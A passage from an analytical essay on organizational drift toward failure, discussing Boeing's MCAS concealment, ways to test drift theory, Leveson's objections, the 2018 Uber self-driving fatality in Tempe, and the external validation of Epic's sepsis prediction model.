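The House committee saw a wider problem, which it called a culture of concealment. Its best evidence is a record of a Boeing meeting in June 2013, three years before the redesign. Employees discussed presenting MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing trim system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. The plan therefore did not originate with the two pilots in 2016. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports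 that Republicans on the committee called its report partisan, but that objection does not affect the 2013 meeting record.

These documents show people hiding a fact that could have led to expensive training, but they do not show that those people expected MCAS to cause a crash. Prosecutors did not allege that the two pilots expected one. An employee could therefore have misled the FAA on purpose while sincerely believing the aircraft was safe. Barkett and colleagues blur this distinction by using the MAX as a case of normalized deviance, which requires sincere belief, while also writing that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode their concerns under commercial pressure.

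Path dependence explains why the aircraft needed MCAS and why simulator training had become so costly to accept, but it does not excuse the decision to withhold the information. Dekker's argument against singling out decisions applies to the choice of an old airframe in 2011, which contributed to the crashes only through years of later engineering. It does not apply to the failure to correct the FAA's training specialists, because anyone could foresee that pilots would handle a system less well if nobody had told them about it.

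No court has settled how far the concealment went. In May 2024 the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December (Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). In May 2025 the two sides signed a new agreement, under which Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and avoid prosecution. The agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

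O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He held that he had no authority to reject the deal, although the Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability". The victims' families appealed. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), three judges ruled in March that they had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and in May the court declined to rehear the case.

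## How far drift can be tested

The main objection to the theory of drift is that its evidence comes from disasters. Researchers studied Alaska Airlines, the space shuttle, the Gaussian copula and the 737 MAX because something had gone badly wrong, so these cases cannot show how often similar small steps end harmlessly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their own case studies show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure.

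Many longer intervals in aircraft maintenance do no harm. When Alaska lengthened its C check interval in April 1996, it lengthened the intervals for many tasks at once, and only the jackscrew failed. Airlines commonly lengthen intervals as they learn how a type of aircraft wears, and investigators do not study the harmless changes at length.

A short calculation shows what the missing cases would add. Let s be the share of maintenance accidents that followed a lengthened interval, and q the share of all intervals that airlines have lengthened. A lengthened interval is then R times as likely to lead to an accident as an unchanged one, where

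R = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Suppose investigators find a lengthened interval behind 90 per cent of accidents, an invented figure that sounds damning.

| Share of all intervals that airlines lengthened (q) | Relative risk (R) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.5 |

If airlines have lengthened nine intervals in ten, the accident reports are what one would expect if lengthening made no difference. Accident investigations are enough to find s, but finding q requires a count that includes uneventful flights.

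Hindsight would still be a problem even if researchers picked their accidents at random. An investigator who knows the outcome looks for decisions that led to it and easily overlooks those that didn't. Dekker, for example, left out the one time Alaska Airlines shortened the interval between greasings. The investigator also chooses when the account begins, and one that starts three years before an accident will describe a different drift from one that starts thirty years before.

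Some critics within the safety profession reject the idea altogether, arguing that "drift" is a new label for ordinary human fallibility. They also object that an analyst who assumes drift will fit any history to Dekker's five features and then treat the fit as confirmation. The second objection is fair, since the features are broad enough to fit most large organizations. But ordinary fallibility would produce mistakes in both directions, including too much caution. Researchers can check whether the mistakes mostly reduced the safety margin, as drift implies.

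### Near misses in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid hindsight by deciding in advance what to tell each participant. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) used this method in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* to study near misses, which they defined as events where chance helped avert a failure.

In their first study, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a near miss and after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure. If real organizations judge their managers this way, a manager who avoided failure only by luck has little reason to change anything.

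The later studies tested whether near misses also affect what people choose to do. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. In the exercises, participants entered decisions about daily operations on a computer, which also showed estimates of wheel damage. Those who knew about the near misses chose the riskier option more readily.

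Those people might have been learning from evidence, because an operation that keeps running without failure may be safer than it looked. A near miss can lower or raise the estimated chance of failure, depending on how it is counted. Suppose a manager thinks the chance of failure on each run is equally likely to be 5 or 30 per cent, an average of 17.5 per cent. If the next run ends without failure and the manager counts it as a success, the average falls to 15.6 per cent. Suppose also that near misses happen twice as often as failures, so that they occur on 10 per cent of runs if the chance of failure is 5 per cent and on 60 per cent if it is 30 per cent. A manager who recognizes the same run as a near miss should raise the average to about 26 per cent.

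Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating did not fully explain their results. Participants felt less at risk after near misses but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculated that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules.

These experiments support one part of the theory, the feedback imbalance, without relying on accident cases. They fit the O-rings better than the jackscrew, because nobody was tracking the jackscrew's wear. They do not test whether the effect accumulates over years, or whether it persists in an organization with committees and inspectors whose job is to question it.

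In a follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) used situations such as a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a dangerous storm. They found that some types of near miss make people complacent and others make them act, so a theory of drift cannot assume that every near miss weakens caution. Two of the three researchers had run the original experiments, so the study extends the earlier finding but is not an independent replication.

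### Records from before the accident

Researchers can also avoid hindsight by using reports that people wrote before they knew the outcome. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a count of the anomalies that NASA staff reported on shuttle missions before and after the two disasters. Staff reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the later ones that preceded each disaster. The researchers who made the count, including Dillon and Tinsley, thought reports fell because people had stopped regarding some anomalies as worth reporting, not because engineers had removed the causes.

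A falling count can also have an innocent explanation, since engineers usually fix many of a new vehicle's faults in its first years. To distinguish this from normalization, researchers need to know whether a fault continued after people stopped reporting it as an anomaly. Foam loss did continue. It had occurred on at least 30 missions before Columbia's last flight, and months before that flight NASA downgraded it from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item". This is much better evidence of normalization than the falling count alone, although researchers still chose to study NASA because it had lost two shuttles.

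Two other studies in the review looked at ordinary work rather than starting from a disaster. In a study with 28 participants, one team observed and interviewed train drivers and reported that they had come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster. On some journeys they routinely drove under caution signals the whole way. Another team interviewed 28 people in aviation and found that experienced pilots had grown used to flying in bad weather and took more risks than less experienced ones. Both studies found that people had become used to a hazard, but neither could show how much more often such people have accidents. Experienced pilots may also be better at flying in bad weather.

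### What the research consists of

Studies of that kind are rare. Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 and ended up with 33 works on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries, including healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation. They list the kind of evidence in each work, so the works can be roughly grouped by evidence.

| Kind of work | Number |
|---|---|
| Conceptual articles | 13 |
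| Case studies | 7 |
| Studies using interviews, observation or focus groups | 5 |
| Analyses of incidents, policies or legal claims | 4 |
| Reviews of other research | 4 |

None of these designs measures how many organizations relaxed a standard without harm. Sedlar and colleagues wrote that the literature so far was mostly discussion, with little measurement of real interventions or reductions in risk. They recommended experiments with fictional workplace scenarios, in which researchers could change one factor at a time.

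They used the 33 works to build a model in which people become used to a risk, depart from procedure, suffer no bad consequences and so depart further. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures contribute to this cycle. They called the model preliminary and untested, and only one person had coded the texts.

Barkett and colleagues rely on the review more heavily than it can support. They cite it as consistent evidence from every sector examined, and infer that these dynamics occur in any organization that manages risk under competitive pressure. But the review searched for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, so it found works by people who already considered the concept useful. Researchers who looked for normalization and did not find it would be less likely to publish under that name. The findings also differ between sectors.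 Eight of the nine works on energy and process industries describe people becoming used to risk, but only three of the fourteen on healthcare do. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that blame in medicine may keep the subject hidden. That is plausible, but the process may also be less common there.

The theory of drift is also difficult to use for measurement. In 2014 Dekker and Pruchnicki examined several theories of accidents, including control theory and resilience engineering, and asked whether each could explain what drives a gradual shift in norms and whether it could track and represent that shift over time. Dekker's five features do well on the first question and badly on the second, because they suggest causes but include no unit of measurement and no rule for deciding how far an organization has drifted.

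Dekker and Pruchnicki say that risk grows before an accident but goes "essentially unrecognised". This makes drift awkward to measure, because an organization that measures its own drift and takes the result seriously has recognized the risk. An outside observer could measure the drift, or the organization could record figures without understanding them, as Alaska Airlines did when it kept a full record of its greasing intervals.

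### A small simulation

Simulation can show what follows from the theory's assumptions, but it cannot prove that drift occurs. One common method is system dynamics, in which a modeller specifies how several quantities affect one another and then calculates how they change over time. Sedlar and colleagues cite Mohammadi and Tavakolan's 2019 system dynamics model of production pressure in construction. A much smaller model with invented numbers is enough to show the logic.

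It has three variables. M is the safety margin as a share of the original one. V, for vigilance, is the share of the original margin that people still consider necessary. The third, p, is the chance of an accident in a given year. All three follow simple rules:

M next year = 0.9 × M + 0.1 × V

V next year = 0.8 × V, or 1 if there was an accident

p = 0.1% × 100^(1 − M)

Each year, the organization moves its margin a tenth of the way towards the level people think it needs. A year without an accident reduces that level by a fifth. The chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent with the full margin and would be 10 per cent with none.

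The rules create two feedback loops. In the first, a quiet year lowers vigilance, which lets the margin shrink, but the risk is still so small that the next year is probably quiet too. The second loop counteracts the first, because a smaller margin makes an accident more likely and an accident restores vigilance. The second loop has no effect until an accident happens, so for many years only the first operates.

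If M and V both start at 1, an organization that has had no accident develops as follows:

| Year | Margin left | Chance of an accident that year | Chance of no accident so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 10 | 59% | 0.7% | 97% |
| 15 | 38% | 1.8% | 91% |
| 20 | 23% | 3.4% | 79% |

Of 1,000 organizations that follow these rules, about 790 go twenty years without an accident. Investigators would study the other 210 and find a long erosion in most of them. They would be right about each case but could not know that the 790 without accidents had eroded even further.

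After an accident in year 20, the margin takes some six years to recover to about 39 per cent, which is still below its starting level, and then shrinks again as memories fade. Sedlar and colleagues describe a similar "cycle of failure" proposed by the researcher Heimann, in which an organization first tries hard to avoid dangerous actions. After a period with few accidents, it starts removing precautions that seem wasteful and continues until a major failure.

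The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions. If regular inspections keep V from falling below 0.5, the margin never drops below half and the annual risk never exceeds 1 per cent, which is ten times the initial risk. If V falls by only 2 per cent a year instead of 20, the organization still has 80 per cent of its margin after twenty years. The theory of drift holds only if people lose vigilance fairly quickly. Researchers would have to measure how quickly in organizations that are still operating safely, because a simulation can't show it.

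### Leveson's objection to complexity theory

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who helped write the report on the Columbia accident, objects to the use of complexity theory in this field, though not to systems thinking as such. *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems* (Qureshi, 2008) named her accident model and Rasmussen's as two notable attempts to capture how whole organizations change. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues against Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher. It does not cite Dekker, but her objection also applies to his account.

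Leveson argues that researchers created complexity theory to describe natural systems, in which seemingly independent agents arrange themselves into an order that nobody designed. The weather is one example, and some human communities may be another. By contrast, people design aircraft, know the design, and can usually predict how the whole aircraft will behave. She argues that the same is true of many social systems, including a company's management structure and aviation regulation, because people designed those too.

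She also rejects the division of systems into complicated ones, which lack emergent properties, and complex ones, which have them. In the systems theory she prefers, any system can have emergent properties, and safety is one that engineers can design for and control. Accidents result from inadequate control of hazards. A good safety programme therefore analyses every planned change in advance and has procedures for detecting unplanned changes, including changes in the assumptions behind the original design.

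If Leveson is right, complexity alone does not make such organizations impossible to regulate. Cilliers ruled out exact prediction, but a regulator seldom needs it. An engineer could have said that the jackscrew needed grease more often than every 2,550 hours without being able to predict the date it would fail.

Dekker could reply that a regulatory system's design differs from its behaviour in use, just as an aircraft in a hangar differs from one in service. Alaska Airlines' process for approving maintenance intervals was designed, but nobody planned the growth in the end-play interval that came from heavier flying. The people who run the controls also have limited time and information, so the controls can weaken along with the rest of the system.

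This reply explains why designed controls decay, but it doesn't show that the decay was unpredictable or beyond anyone's control. The manufacturer's design engineers would probably have caught the change in 1996 if a rule had required them to approve any longer interval for a part whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Leveson's approach leads directly to such a rule, while complexity theory gives much less guidance about what to change. She is therefore more convincing on prevention, but Dekker is more convincing on why an organization with such a rule may gradually stop applying it properly.

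They also disagree about the pressure behind drift. Leveson holds that safety and productivity go together in hazardous industries and conflict only in the short term. That exception matters because Dekker's theory is about decisions on budgets and schedules, which managers make in the short term. They mostly agree about near misses and luck. Leveson points out that an operator can repeat an unsafe action for a long time without an accident because the other conditions for one happen to be absent.

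### What would count against a claim of drift

A claim that an organization drifted into failure combines several statements about its history, and evidence can contradict each of them.

| Statement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The safety margin shrank | Sound new data showed that the old standard was stricter than necessary |
| It shrank by small steps | One change accounts for most of the loss |
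| The steps had a direction | Cuts and increases in the margin were about equally common |
| The people involved did not see the danger | Documents from the time show that they saw it and went ahead |

The expansion of MCAS does not meet the standard of small steps, and the decision to launch Challenger does not meet the standard of unseen danger. The years of O-ring damage before that launch fit these standards much better. So does the growth of Alaska's greasing interval, although the evidence that its changes favoured one direction is weaker than it looks. From Douglas's original recommendation, the interval increased five times and decreased once. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be increases about 11 per cent of the time (7 in 64). The sizes of the changes strengthen the case, as the final interval was more than seven times the original.

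The first row of the table is the hardest to apply in practice, because a relaxed standard can be a sign of learning. If new safety data regularly preceded such changes, the organization was probably learning. If the changes instead followed a rival's product launch or a budget cut, drift is the better explanation. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for AI developers' safety policies.

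An organization could pass all four tests without its drift having caused the accident. To test the causal claim, researchers would have to choose a group of organizations before any accident, write down how they will measure the margin, and record it every year. Suppose 200 organizations with badly eroded margins each have a 1 per cent risk of an accident per year, and 200 with intact margins each have a 0.1 per cent risk. Over five years, researchers would expect about ten accidents in the first group and one in the second. Fatal airline crashes are far too rare for this, but researchers could count more frequent events, such as early replacements of worn parts. If the organizations with eroded margins had no more of these events than the others, that would be strong evidence against the theory, however well it described past accidents.

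## Uber's fatal self-driving test crash in Tempe

To measure drift, a researcher needs a known starting safety margin. Alaska Airlines had a greasing interval in flight hours, and the shuttle engineers had at least a calculated depth of erosion. Uber's engineers had nothing comparable for the software its self-driving test cars used to recognize pedestrians. The company had other safeguards but gave up several before one of its cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

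The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors, computers and driving software. An Uber employee, called a vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The report describes experimental software that Uber changed within months, so it is poor evidence of how well later driverless cars detect people.

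### The last six seconds

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, at 9:58 p.m. The car was approaching at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's way |
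| 5.2 | Unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Assumed it was stationary, then that it was moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then that it was moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
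| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash but never classified it as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, which showed which way it was moving. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or following its lane. The software also made no allowance for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

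Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Uber's engineers had designed the software to brake hard after the delay only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

Limits on braking added to the problem caused by the delay. The engineers had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching full permitted braking took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 m/s³, which would have cut the impact speed to between 20 and 25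 mph. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear, about half a second at a normal pace.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

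### The safeguards Uber gave up

Volvo sold the XC90 with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the car's brake controller had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Letting two systems compete for the brakes could be dangerous, so the decision to switch Volvo's off was reasonable if something else did the same job.

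Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had resolved the conflict between its system and Volvo's. It had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority.

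Uber restricted emergency braking because its software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end collisions to sudden braking, but they show why an engineer might worry about it. Macrae cites press reports that suggest a commercial reason too. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and Uber restricted emergency braking a few days later.

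The delay would have looked like an improvement because of the feedback imbalance that Dekker describes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software raises a false alarm every 10 hours and meets a real emergency every 10,000 hours, so that only one in 1,001 alarms is real. Engineers who add a one-second delay will see the ride become smoother within days, but they may not see a case where the lost second matters until after more than a year of continuous driving.

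Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

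The change removed the second operator and gave the remaining one a tablet to look at. On the fatal trip, she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If a colleague had looked away just as often, and independently, both would have been looking away at the same time for about 12 per cent of the trip (0.34 × 0.34). The true figure could have been higher, because a colleague with notes to write might have looked down more often, or lower, because few people would stream a television show with a colleague beside them.

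### One person as the remaining safeguard

Uber relied on the operator to make up for each missing safeguard. She was supposed to brake in place of Volvo's system, during the one-second delay, and whenever Uber's software could not prevent a crash. If she stopped watching, all three protections would fail together. Suppose an operator and an automatic braking system each miss one hazard in 20, independently of each other. Both will miss the same hazard only one time in 400, but if the company switches off the automatic system, the operator alone will miss one in 20.

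People monitor an automated system less carefully as they come to trust it, which psychologists call automation complacency. The less often a system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but such a rule does little to keep a person attentive.

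Uber's software may have failed often. Macrae cites a press report that in the three weeks before the crash, Uber's cars went only one to three miles between interventions. Many of those interventions may have been minor or prompted by an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, for instance, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Dangerous failures without a warning were probably much rarer, and an operator used to alerts may come to wait for them.

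Managers had evidence that operators did not always watch the road. Each car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It kept no record of how many recordings supervisors had checked, so nobody could estimate how common violations were.

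The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had knowingly broken a rule, and local rationality is not an excuse for that. But Uber could have predicted that some operator would eventually stop watching, and it designed a system with almost nothing else to prevent a crash when that happened.

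### Failure conditions that nobody had listed

Uber restricted where and when its software could drive. Around Tempe, the cars could drive by day or night, but only on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, and not on highways or in heavy rain or snow. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. The conditions a company allows may include some that the car can't handle safely. The road where the crash happened met all of Uber's conditions.

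Engineers can calculate when a worn thread will strip because they know its dimensions and material, but they cannot read through a learned perception system's code and find that it will mistake a woman beside a bicycle for a vehicle. The system picks up patterns from a large number of examples, and nobody writes out the rules it ends up using. Engineers have to test it, and there are too many combinations of scene features to test them all. Ten features, such as lighting, clothing and distance, with five possible values each, give nearly 10 million combinations (5¹⁰). This makes the technology unruly in Wynne's sense, since even its developers learn its limits by using it.

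Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, for a total of about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a death could not rule out a rate of one death per 190,000 miles. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles. That calculation for Uber also assumes that the software stayed the same, but Uber kept changing it. According to Macrae, new versions could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests.

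However, Uber knew or could have found out about some of the software's limits. Its engineers had chosen to discard an object's history whenever its classification changed, and had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators regularly met such pedestrians, and the company used motorized dummies to train operators for these encounters. Engineers could have simulated a pedestrian whose label kept changing to see how the rest of the software responded, even though nobody could have listed every object the classifier would get wrong. Macrae cites reports that Uber gave simulation a low priority.

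After the crash, Uber tested its September 2018 software on the same scene. The software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This shows that the engineers had corrected a failure they knew about, but it gives little information about failures they had not yet found.

### Arizona's light oversight

Arizona had deliberately made testing easy. In 2015 the governor issued an executive order that let companies test automated cars with or without a person inside and did not require them to apply. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside, and the state had no process for checking those statements. Uber did not submit a statement because it always had an operator in the car.

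Arizona was also competing for the business. Uber moved test cars there after California revoked their registrations. In December 2016 the governor announced that Arizona "welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads", according to a University of York course page on FutureLearn. By then, Uber had been testing in the state for months without the public knowing.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, had none for automated driving. It invited developers to submit safety assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By late 2019, only 16 companies had submitted one, although California alone had issued 62 testing permits. Uber did not violate federal standards by switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because they did not require cars to have it.

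In Dekker's account, the protective structure usually weakens while it continues to operate, as at the FAA. Arizona officials had hardly built one, and Uber had little internal protection either. Its self-driving group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona under the same rules.

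### Macrae's account of the organization

Carl Macrae, who studies risk at Nottingham University Business School, analysed 48 public documents about the crash, including NTSB files, Uber's reviews and press investigations. He sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organizational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural. His main contribution is showing how these sources reinforced one another. Uber's former chief executive had said that if the company was not among the first with self-driving cars, "Uber is no longer a thing". Managers reportedly sought to log many autonomous miles, which favoured running more cars with one operator in each. The software then depended more on that operator's attention.

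Macrae also describes a "learning lag", in which a company's tests produce surprises faster than its staff can study them. Suppose a fleet produces 100 surprising events a week and analysts can review 80. After ten weeks the backlog is 200 events, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. At Uber, several serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement, reportedly went unreviewed for days. A few days before the crash, a manager who thought the fleet was too large for its staff recommended, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary". Cutting the second operator made the lag worse by putting more cars on the road and leaving only one person in each to notice what went wrong.

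Macrae concludes that a company should limit its testing to what it can learn from. This is more practical than most advice from drift theory, because a company can count its unreviewed events every week. The rest of his framework is harder to test, because its 24 patterns of risk all come from one accident and, like Dekker's five features, are broad enough to fit many organizations. Much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press interviews after the crash, when people had reason to distance themselves from the decisions. Macrae calls the framework provisional. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (2024) extends it to AI in healthcare and adds patterns of resilience that may counter the risks.

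Only part of the Uber case fits Dekker's theory. Removing the second operator after months of apparently successful testing looks like drift. But Uber's design turned off Volvo's braking system whenever the software drove, so some of the safety margin was missing from the start. At least one manager had also warned about the danger.

### Testing and recalls since the crash

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. It had removed the one-second delay, and a new camera sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Pennsylvania had by then published guidance, influenced by the crash, in which it asked companies testing above 25 mph to use a second person or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in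 the state applied, and officials sent every application back for more information.

California required permits and an annual count of disengagements, times when the software or the operator ended automated driving. The NTSB reported the criticism that a developer could improve its count by making the software slower to disengage, which would bring the car closer to the limits of safe operation. The requirement could therefore encourage developers to take more risk. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which gives regulators a record that does not depend on how often an operator takes over.

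Companies have also removed the operator. In 2019 only Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a California permit to test without one, and it had not yet begun. It now carries paying passengers in several cities with nobody in the driver's seat. In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 cars to correct software after some hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 because cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 such cases and reported that they continued after Waymo updated the software. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026.

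## Hospitals and the Epic sepsis model

Unlike Uber, which wrote its own driving software and could change it within months, hospitals often buy their prediction models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. In the United States that company is usually Epic Systems. In 2021, 56 per cent of hospitals and health systems used Epic's records system, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A hospital chooses a records system to run everything from prescriptions to billing, and can then switch on the system's prediction models with little further deliberation.

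One of these models predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Sepsis kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls Epic's model perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, and cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent rise in mortality. Early sepsis looks like many other illnesses, so doctors would benefit greatly from a warning that came before they suspected it.

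### What the model predicted

Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a logistic regression, which multiplies items from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and turns the total into a risk score. The software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. When a score passed a threshold, staff received an alert. Each hospital chose the threshold and who received the alerts.

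Epic had trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan, one of the model's main critics, pointed out that hospitals bill for sepsis differently and that clinicians miss cases. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would act. Antibiotics were also among its inputs, so a score could rise because a clinician had already started treatment.

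Hospitals had good reasons to adopt the model anyway. From 2017, Epic ran an "honor roll" that paid hospitals for using predictive algorithms and making other upgrades. STAT found that these payments reached $1 million, according to *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's. Hospitals could have built one or bought one elsewhere, but Epic's was free and already installed.

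Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic also published accuracy figures and training details on its UserWeb, a site for customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Hospitals could read this evidence, but they had no independent test to compare it with.

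### The 2021 validation

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles, Singh and colleagues examined the scores that the model had calculated at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared these scores with their own definition of sepsis, which drew on federal surveillance criteria and clinical signs as well as diagnostic codes. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

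| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitalizations | 38,455 (27,697 patients) |
| Hospitalizations with sepsis | 2,552 (7%) |
| AUC | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Hospitalizations that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases it caught in patients who had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7%) |

Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts, or 12 per cent, concerned a patient with sepsis. If staff had reassessed patients every time a score exceeded 6, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have assessed 109 patients for each case they found. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, but the misses were less harmful than that figure suggests, because 60 per cent of the missed patients received timely antibiotics anyway.

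Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

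The objection is fair about false alarms, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67 per cent the model already missed. Nor would it have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds. The 183 patients are a potential benefit, but to find them staff would have had to keep taking alerts seriously when only about one in 38 led to such a patient.

Epic also cited hospitals that had reported fewer deaths after adopting the model. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests such an improvement, a before-and-after comparison that found 44 per cent lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital. They warn that the study identified patients by billing codes and that staff who were watching for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases.

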